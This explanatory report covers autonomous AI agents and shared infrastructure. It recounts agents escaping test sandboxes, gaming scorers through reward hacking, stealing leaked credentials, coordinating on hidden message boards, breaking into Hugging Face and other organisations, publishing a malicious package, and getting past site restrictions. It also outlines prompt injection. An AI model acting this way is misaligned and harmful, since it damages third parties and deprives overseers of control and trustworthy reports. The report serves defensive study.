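# Defending shared digital infrastructure against autonomous AI agents

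## What is an autonomous agent, and why are shared systems exposed to it?

An autonomous agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out many steps without a person approving each one. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and waits for the next, an agent can install software, query databases, sign in to accounts and change records, and it may continue for hours. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and maintain servers. In 2026, some agents also acted on other people's systems without permission, including some that their own developers were testing.

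The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The agent operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and sets its task. The platform operator runs a system on which agents act. One company can hold all three roles at once, for example when it tests its own agent on its own servers.

### From model to agent

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the United States standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, and the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. Australia's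 Digital Transformation Agency depicts this loop as perceiving, reasoning and acting, with feedback from each action into the next round.

Suppose a city planner asks an agent for a chart of local rainfall since 1990. The model first requests a charting package, and the scaffolding downloads and installs it. Next the model writes a query to a public weather database, and the scaffolding sends it with an access key the planner obtained earlier. The database returns an error because the query gave the dates in the wrong format. The model rewrites the dates, and the second query succeeds. The model then draws the chart and reports that it has finished, and the loop ends.

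A scheduled script could do the same job if a programmer had written down every step. Tang and Saadé (2026) write in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that an agent differs because it chooses its tools and intermediate steps while it runs, so nobody can list all its possible actions beforehand. The date error shows how this can be useful. But the model receives a refusal for lack of permission in the same form as an error about a misspelt date, as text after which it must produce another step.

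The planner's access key is a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves to a system who is making a request and what they may do. The simplest systems check only the key, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. The charting package came from a package registry, a public or internal store from which software installs the components it needs. Those components often need further components, so one installation can bring in code by dozens of people the planner has never heard of.

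Least privilege is the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs. Here that means a key that can read the weather database but not alter it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives examples of the rule being broken. One is a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Another is an agent that installs security updates and has permission to write almost anywhere on a company's machines. When an insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, it deletes the logs, which investigators would later want.

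Outbound control limits which outside addresses a program can reach. The planner's agent needs only the registry and the weather database, so a strict setting would block every other address. Such a limit is often part of a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems.

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to those who could repair it. No update exists, so defenders have to rely on measures that limit the damage once the flaw is exploited, such as least privilege and outbound control. Once a flaw is public, defenders have to install the repair before attackers exploit it. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, expects agents to shorten the time defenders have, because agents make it easier to turn a published warning into a working attack.

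### What makes infrastructure shared

Shared infrastructure means systems that many unrelated parties depend on, such as package registries, code and data hosts, cloud services and public websites. These systems are designed to accept content from strangers. Public package registries, for example, accept code from people their staff have never met, and other people's computers then run it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes one abuse of this openness, in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one. An agent that loads new packages as it works has more chances to load the wrong one.

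A flaw in a shared component exposes everyone who uses that component. In *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, Komaitis (2026) gives the example of Log4Shell, which became a global emergency because millions of systems relied on the same piece of open-source software. Koch describes a more recent case, the "Copy Fail" flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's cloud computing. An attacker who already had a low-level account on an unpatched machine, possibly through a stolen password, could use Copy Fail to take full control of it. Sharing also helps defenders, since one corrected version protects every user who installs it. But users install it at very different speeds, and the slow ones remain vulnerable after the flaw becomes public.

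Credentials also connect one party to another. A company may store its cloud key in a testing service run by a second company, and a leak there gives attackers access to the first company's systems. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Attackers can also reach victims through software or services they trust, which is called a supply-chain attack. Komaitis cites the SolarWinds compromise as one that spread through such trust relationships.

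Komaitis argues more broadly that agents can work out how systems fit together from the internet's machine-readable public documentation, standard interfaces and open code repositories. Existing protocols can establish who is connecting, he says, but not easily whether an agent is acting within the authority someone gave it. His article is an opinion piece and contains no measurements, though its description of the architecture is hard to dispute. He rejects a more closed internet as the remedy. A registry or public website could hardly close itself off without giving up its purpose, so its operator has to limit what each stranger can do once admitted.

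### Who can stop an agent

An agent can exceed the task its operator set even when no attacker is involved. In August 2026 an Australian user asked an assistant to book him a gym class. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* reports that the assistant found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without being asked, and could not put the person back. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the incident as an example of specification gaming, where a system achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with the person's intent.

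The agent operator has the most opportunities to stop an agent of this kind. They can withhold permissions before the work begins, require approval for particular steps, interrupt the run, or reverse the result. The gym user learned of the removal only when the assistant reported it, and when he asked the assistant to undo the change, it said it could not. The booking company could have intervened earlier by having its servers refuse any reservation outside the permitted period.

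When an attacker directs an agent, fewer people are able or willing to stop it, and who can do so depends largely on who runs the agent. The attacker may have hijacked someone else's agent, for instance through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email telling a mail assistant to download a harmful program. The legitimate operator can still halt that agent and cancel its credentials after noticing the change. If the attacker runs the agent, there is no legitimate operator to halt it, but the developer can close the attacker's account if the model runs on the developer's machines. With an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone with the hardware can run and alter, the developer has no account to close, so the platform operator must stop the agent as it enters or soon after.

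Official categories do not always cover both forms. NIST asked for advice on hijacked models, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still threaten security, but it excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. Koch includes attackers' own agents, along with agents that attackers compromise and company agents that act with too much freedom.

Koch's scheme does not cover an agent that nobody controls. Such an agent remains hypothetical, but one could arise if an operator abandoned a running agent or lost access to it, or if an agent obtained computing resources outside its operator's reach. Some of the conditions that could lead to this are ordinary. Tang and Saadé note that agents may move between computing environments and operate continuously over long periods. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with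 more than 20 leaders and specialists, includes the study of AI systems that attack the infrastructure hosting them among its ten most cost-effective priorities. Several of its authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security testing or agent monitoring, and the ranking does not estimate how likely such an attack is.

Even an agent without an operator needs a machine, a network connection and usually some credentials. The company that hosts the machine can switch it off, the owner of a stolen account can cancel the key, and a platform operator can refuse the agent's requests. But each of them has to notice the agent first, and if copies run in several places, switching off one machine leaves the other copies running.

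### Why "determined" is a better test than "rogue"

A platform operator will seldom know at first which of these agents it is dealing with, but it can see how the agent behaves. A determined agent is one that keeps trying new routes after being blocked, whether its goal came from a criminal, a careless instruction or a flaw in training. For example, after being refused access to data, it might look for another account and then try a different service to reach the same data. A faulty script that sends the same refused request ten thousand times is not a determined agent, because it never tries a new route.

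The word "rogue" suggests a motive, and specialists disagree about whether to use it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a security test had left its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online host for AI models and datasets, to get the test's hidden answers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected the label in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He said the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it," though he considered its behaviour cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted "rogue" to mean that the agent went far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying that it had formed malicious goals. He also disputed that the agent had simply followed instructions, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task.

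Both men describe the same events but disagree about what counts as following an instruction. The difference matters to the developer, who has to decide whether to correct the task, the training or the test environment. It may also help predict what an agent will do next, because one looking for test answers might stop once it has them, while a thief's agent might go on to the customer records. But the operator of the system under attack faces the same requests and misused credentials either way. Asking the agent would not settle much, since the Australian Signals Directorate warns that some AI systems have given false information about their actions and intentions. The operator has to block the access first and can leave investigators to determine the motive.

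### Agents beside malicious software and human intruders

| | Ordinary malicious software | Human intruder | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Machine speed, along a path its author fixed | The time a person needs to read, think and type | Machine speed, with pauses while the model produces each step |
| Number | Copies cost almost nothing | As many people as someone can recruit | As many copies as someone has the computing power to run |
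| Persistence | Repeats its programmed attempts until someone removes it | Tires, sleeps or gives up | Continues until it reaches its goal, a set limit or a shutdown |
| Change of plan | Only among the options its author wrote | Improvises | Builds new steps from the result of the last one |

No single trait in the table makes agents wholly new. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which Tang and Saadé offer as a comparison, trading algorithms reacted to one another faster than people could supervise them and temporarily erased about $1 trillion of market value within minutes. Human intruders have always changed their plans. An agent can both act too fast for human supervision and change its plans as it goes. It can sign in once and then carry out thousands of actions, and it can start further agents to handle parts of the job. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the same instruction can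 lead to different actions each time, so a defender who has studied one run cannot assume the next will be the same.

Defenders can use what agents have in common with older threats. Like malicious software, an agent runs on a computer that somebody can disconnect. Like a human intruder, it depends on openings such as unrepaired flaws and loosely guarded keys. Woodward saw no wholly new method of hacking in the Hugging Face case, but he was struck that the agent combined several weaknesses and kept going into a live system. Cancelling a stolen key shuts out any program, person or agent that depends on it, but an agent may have taken thousands of steps before anyone thinks to cancel it.

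## How did OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their sandboxes and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face. They got out through an internal package store that OpenAI had set up so they would not need the internet. Once outside, they collected keys that other people had left in public places. They entered Hugging Face by uploading datasets, which its servers opened automatically. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI's staff had noticed some of this behaviour as early as May.

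Most of the detail comes from three documents. OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026. Hugging Face published its own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, in late July, and Schneier (2026) reprints its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts agree closely, but OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's, as Fortune (2026) reported, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

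### A test with one way out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with one specified weakness, which the agent has to turn into a working attack. A successful attack exposes a hidden string, the flag, which the agent submits as proof. OpenAI wanted to find the upper limit of what its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing dangerous cyber work.

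Most of the agents in the attack, about 95% according to Wijk and colleagues, ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and to work with other agents. About 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

Each agent worked in a sandbox without a direct internet connection but still had to install software. For this, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory downloaded it from the internet and kept it for later requests. OpenAI relied on Artifactory to do nothing for the agents except deliver packages. OpenAI also gave many agents the same credential, so agents from separate jobs signed in to Artifactory as the same user.

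### From a missing file to a message board

The behaviour started in training, where OpenAI gives a model many tasks and rewards it for success. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files in Google Drive and the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file behind in Artifactory.

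On May 12 another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day more agents found such notes and began adding their own, and over time the store became what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents' shared credential let them write to the store as well as read from it, so they did not have to break anything to do this. OpenAI meant agents on separate tasks to work separately, but that separation failed before any of them had forced a way onto the internet.

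By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them use Artifactory as a relay to contact outside addresses. Some of the know-how came from the message board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research job, which did have filtered web access, found six exposed keys belonging to Hugging Face users. They used the keys to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small relay program on its hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but agents were already using strangers' Hugging Face accounts six weeks earlier, before the model that later drove the attack had begun training. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that training to June 11, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

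In late May, an internal team at OpenAI observed an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not mention any action that followed. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. Meanwhile, the new model trained with access to Artifactory, and therefore to the messages earlier agents had left there.

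### Two alarms and a restart

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run found another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential, expecting its rights to stay limited, but the flaw let them exchange it for an administrator's credential. One agent then created a permanent account on Artifactory, and others installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server.

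The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm after detecting something inside the research network scanning other machines for open services. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain the decision, but hacking tests set off hacking alarms, so this one may have looked like normal activity.

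The run went on for another week, until the volume of agent activity caused an Artifactory outage late on July 4. On July 5 responders found the unauthorised account, the add-ons and changes to the store's settings. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. By July 6 they had a rebuilt store running. They had also removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the faulty function, restricted the requests agents could make and reported the flaw to JFrog. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed that day. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

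The repair closed the flaw that agents had used in June, but the restarted test had the same unsolvable tasks, and agents could still get out through the store. Deleting the old messages did not change the research model, which had trained while the message board was running. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. According to OpenAI's log, an agent reached a public website at 00:06 on July 8.

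Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlighted OpenAI's admission that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a reasonable defense for May, when one team saw a few odd incidents, but a weaker one for June 27. By then responders knew which test was responsible and that its agents were communicating and moving through the network. On July 5 they also learned that agents had gained administrator control of a server. OpenAI seems to have lacked someone who knew about all of these events and had the authority to keep the test closed.

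### Out through the store

On July 8, agents found that they could still create folders in the rebuilt store with just the permission needed to install packages, and they began writing messages in the folder names. Wijk and colleagues say July's main message board began at about 23:00 UTC that evening. The first message was a request for ideas on a task whose agent had concluded, correctly or not, that the specified weakness could never expose the flag. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

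On July 9 one agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, and a second agent independently did the same that night. When the second agent tried to connect directly to the internet, OpenAI's outbound controls correctly blocked it. But the controls allowed Artifactory to connect to the outside, and Artifactory did not reliably block agents' requests. The agent exploited a further flaw in Artifactory and got out.

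Working through the store was awkward, and agents soon found a better base. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running an application connected with CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, anyone on the internet could reach the application without signing in. Agents took full control of the customer's container, an isolated portion of a shared machine, and ran commands from it. The vulnerability was in the customer's application, which accepted code from anyone who found its address. Modal confirmed that the agents did not break out of the container.

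Agents also found a leaked key in an archive of publicly posted text. The key gave them access to a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, where they kept files and further credentials. On July 10, an agent searching Hugging Face found 14 users' keys in a public dataset. It checked that the keys allowed changes to the users' accounts, then posted them on the message board. Both services accepted a valid key as proof of the user's identity, so every agent that read the board could act as those users.

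### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face's servers open the datasets that people upload to show visitors a preview. A carefully built dataset could make the servers do more than read it. At 04:38 UTC on July 11, an agent's dataset made one of these servers return its own configuration, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. Less than half an hour later, the credentials were on the message board. At 16:07, an agent used a second flaw in the same software to run a command on a server for the first time.

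By OpenAI's count, the agents went on to run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. From there they collected more credentials and used them to reach other systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access in several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. A program that reads datasets doesn't need credentials with such broad access, and least privilege would have kept them out of its reach. A limit did hold in one case, when a GPT-5.6 agent took temporary credentials from another worker and tried to use them to search more of the cluster. The attempt failed because the credentials covered only that worker's own machine.

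On July 12 agents used a stolen key to connect the Modal container to Hugging Face's private company network. Hugging Face's code repositories were open only to machines on that network, so the connection gave the container access to them. The agents downloaded four private repositories. On July 13 an agent altered code in a private repository and proposed merging the change. The proposal was closed without being merged. If the change had gone into a release, the intrusion could have become a supply-chain attack on Hugging Face's users. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that its published packages and container images were clean and that the company had found no tampering with public models or datasets.

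The agents opened little customer content compared with what they could reach. According to the summary that Schneier reprints, they opened only five customer datasets, whose names suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym. They also read some operational records of searches.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. The whole test involved at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. OpenAI withheld the exact number, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the agents went wrong.

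Hugging Face instead counted the agents' actions. It recovered about 17,600, in some 6,280 clusters, from logs the agents had left in the Modal container. The total leaves out any actions those logs did not capture. An outside summary of the reconstruction, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, puts 7,677 of the actions on July 11, the day traffic on the message board also peaked.

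At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI had still not noticed the attack by then, and there is no sign that the agents would have stopped by themselves.

### How the two companies found the connection

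Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. It had worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Over the next few hours agents read 956 stored secrets and extended their control from Artifactory to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. In a separate run that day, agents using a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym that afternoon.

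While going through the Organization 1 account on July 20, responders found credentials for Hugging Face and contacted the company so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, in which it also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. Willison points out that this is how OpenAI learned its agents were behind the attack. A week had passed since the last action Hugging Face recorded. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

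### Why the agents kept looking for a way round

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignment. As evidence for the first factor, it reports that of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never received a correct answer from any model despite many attempts. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely as any other to be discussed there.

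A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's makers estimate that agents cannot attack 30 to 40% of the target programs through the specified weakness. OpenAI's figure is lower, at 22%, possibly because models sometimes reached the flag by another route. An agent given a program it could not attack through the specified weakness could not succeed by following the rules, and the test did not reward it for reporting this and stopping.

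The agents' persistence made matters worse. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, since a model that gives up early is of little use on hard problems. In these evaluations, OpenAI also let agents work for far longer than its products allow. The longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. The effects of persistence and unsolvable tasks are hard to separate, because agents with unsolvable tasks also kept working longest. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed the unsolvable tasks and left everything else the same.

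Training had also rewarded the kind of conduct that followed. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward for a correct answer. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, which the site had no setting for. The agent found that its browser had far more power over the machine than it should have had, and used this to change the time. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that such probing had become more frequent as training went on. This increase would be expected if rewards were teaching the behaviour, but a review after the event cannot prove that they were.

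OpenAI trains its models to exchange information through an official tool, and some had also learned during training to improvise a channel when the tool was missing. The agents on the July board had separate assignments and no instruction to cooperate. But Wijk and colleagues found that they joined the attack partly because they thought it would help the group, and partly because they were generally inclined to help what they called peers.

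The agents' shared Artifactory key explains the earlier stages better than the later ones. In May agents used it to leave notes, and in June they used it as the first step toward becoming administrators. OpenAI removed the key from new jobs before the July restart, but agents had a new message board within two days. By then they were sharing other people's credentials. An agent that found a Hugging Face key could pass it to hundreds of others, so removing the Artifactory key no longer made much difference.

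### How much depended on the prototype

OpenAI stresses that its customers never used these agents in this form. The cyber filters were off, the agents lacked the instructions they get in OpenAI's products, and the main model was an internal prototype. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, adding a product's usual instructions and tools could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The July intrusion is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do something similar.

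GPT-5.6 agents took part alongside the prototype. One reproduced the attack that ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and others read rows from private datasets. These agents also ran without their normal safeguards, but the public could already use the underlying model. So a model did not need the prototype's special training to take part, at least once other agents had found the way in and shared it. It is not known whether GPT-5.6 agents would have got into Hugging Face without that help. Outside researchers cannot test the prototype, because OpenAI restricted access to it after the incident.

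### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing the task as its designers intended. Hugging Face also concluded from the attacker's logs that the agent broke in to steal the reference solutions, which it expected Hugging Face to have.

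Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, and one had checked the method against a real flag. They could then produce the right answer to any task. But they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. An agent with an unsolvable task would fail that check even with the correct flag. Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs that could show what the scorer checked.

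This second account explains more of what happened on July 11. Agents that only wanted the answers would have had little reason to break into Hugging Face, because they could already generate the answers themselves. The second account also has better evidence about motive, since Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from commands. Both accounts may still be true for some of the agents. On July 8, before the flag method had spread, agents were asking one another for test material from Hugging Face. On July 12 they downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file, which might have contained solutions, clues about scoring, or both. One leading coordinator hoped instead that Hugging Face's machines might be running the test's target programs. Agents looked for a connection and found none.

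As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated days before they entered Hugging Face. They attacked because they held a mistaken belief about the scoring, and hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed that motive.

The agents' instructions limited them to the specified weakness, and the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face fell outside the task. This supports Marius Hobbhahn's view that they did not simply follow instructions, over Alan Woodward's view that they did.

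The evidence on the agents' motives is incomplete. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI agents to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also had to accept OpenAI's redactions, though they state that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI's account is the only source for what the agents were trying to do in May, or in OpenAI's own network on July 19.

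## What have other agents done to systems they had no permission to use?

Hugging Face suffered the most serious intrusion that OpenAI has traced to its own agents, but agents have entered or misused many other systems. During security tests in 2026, Anthropic models broke into three organisations. An OpenAI model broke into a real website that it mistook for a practice target, and other OpenAI agents left thousands of notes for one another on a stranger's wiki. Criminals and state-backed groups also gave agents more of their work. In November, Google reported a system that wrote working attack code and launched it without human involvement.

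We know about these cases from developers' disclosures, controlled tests, and security companies' reports on criminals and states. A developer can read its agents' logs and reasoning, so its account is usually the most detailed, but the developer also decides what to look for and what to publish. Only the controlled tests have a known number of attempts, but testers create conditions that customers seldom meet. Security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe, study real attacks, but mostly those that a victim noticed or whose organisers left a server open to the internet.

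### Anthropic's three breaches

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the live systems of three organisations.

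The six runs used a test environment from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for several developers. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden string. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic had left out the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, though the models still had their safety training.

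In four of the runs, the exercise's fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm of the three cases. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In two of them, it wrote that the real company must be part of the exercise.

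Claude Mythos 5 affected the most machines. In its exercise, it found setup instructions telling new employees to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and set out to publish it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number before finding a free email provider that let it sign up. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic security checks removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs packages to scan them for malware. Hidden code in the package sent the company's credentials to a place where Claude could collect them, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems.

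Early in the run, Mythos 5 had noted that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the year on the machines was 2026. When scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were scripted characters in the exercise.

An unreleased research model failed to reach the fictional target in its exercise, then scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

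Anthropic considers the three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's conduct and its developer's intentions. That description fits the research model fairly well, because it stopped when it understood where it was. Opus 4.7, however, recognised that its target was a real company and kept attacking it. Incorrect network settings made the attack possible but do not excuse it. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of good behaviour, whatever the model believed. The research model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop, but each model faced a different exercise, so Anthropic is right to call for more testing before anyone concludes that newer models behave better.

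The oldest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either. Apart from the package, the models exploited well-known weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that required no sign-in.

OpenAI (2026) reported a very similar case from Irregular on August 4. Its model had also been told that it had no internet access, and the fictional target shared a name with a real domain. The model exploited a basic flaw in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. The two companies may be describing the same exercise, and possibly the same website, though neither says so. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. Several developers thus depended on one supplier's network settings, and as of August 4 none of them had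 published a way for outsiders to check those settings.

### Agents that could read the web but not write to it

Many of OpenAI's other cases began with ordinary research questions. On September 4, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported that agents had turned DseWiki, a German software developers' wiki, into a message board. The researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) writes that the agents were taking a web research test and spent weeks exchanging answers.

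The researchers think OpenAI let these agents read the web but not post to it. The agents still left text behind by finding old sites that accepted edits through unusual requests. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent responded by making a backup whose name began with ZZZ (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). The wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up.

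OpenAI acknowledged the case the day after the report appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called the incident similar to ones it had already disclosed and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour, but did not say when it had learned of the posts. Without the outside researchers, the wiki's owner might have had no explanation for thousands of strange edits.

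Volunteers soon searched for the same traces elsewhere. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and was sharing more sites within hours. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman compared findings from six individuals or groups. One researcher listed 18 new sites and the Nightingale group listed 23, but everyone Reuters spoke to put the number above ten.

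Evidence for the additional sites is less direct than OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki case, and Reuters could not verify each one. Investigators found the same usernames and strings of text as on the German wiki, or messages on several sites about the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Some traced network addresses to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but such an address could belong to any Microsoft customer. Identical strings that appeared on unrelated sites at about the same time are less likely to be a coincidence.

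Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that some agents also searched the web for other people's exposed keys to online services and used them to query a crime statistics site run by the FBI. The researchers stressed that the agents had avoided a limit on automated traffic and had not entered a private database. But while sending their queries through a Vanderbilt University web address, the agents wrote one user's key into a log that anyone could read.

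### Heavy use and unauthorised access

The United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) runs a public statistics service called UNCTADstat. Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent researcher, found more than 16,000 requests to it between April 13 and June 19 that he considers very likely to have come from OpenAI's agents. The Wall Street Journal reported his analysis, according to Fakti's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries*. Some of the requests contained labels such as CHATGPTTEST1, which support the link, but anyone sending requests could have added them. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* treats the connection as unconfirmed. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing.

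The 16,000 requests averaged fewer than 250 a day over those weeks, a small load for a public website. The agents' response to refusals is more worrying. They guessed other names for the fields the service expected, and they sent requests through an outside browsing service when their own tools could not make them. The information was public, and nobody has confirmed a breach or theft of data.

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got round the restrictions on an Australian portal of Medicare statistics. It reached files that the government had not meant to publish, according to Playtech's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au încercat să „forțeze” un site al ONU*. The Australian authorities heard about this only in September. TechSpot reports that the only confirmed unauthorised access was to the portal, and that agents accessed public information on several other Australian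 government websites.

Both agents were looking for statistics, and both kept trying after a site refused them. The UNCTAD case is at most persistent misuse of a public service, while the Medicare agent obtained material it had no right to see. A person would usually notice that they had gone from looking for figures to trying to get past a barrier, but an agent may treat the refusal as another error to work around.

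### What a notice from OpenAI means

By September 26 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised or "misaligned" activity by its agents. The notices came from a review of roughly 50 petabytes of records, which OpenAI started after the Hugging Face attack. TechSpot reports that the review costs more than $500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 specialised processors. AI systems pick out possible cases, and human investigators then examine the evidence.

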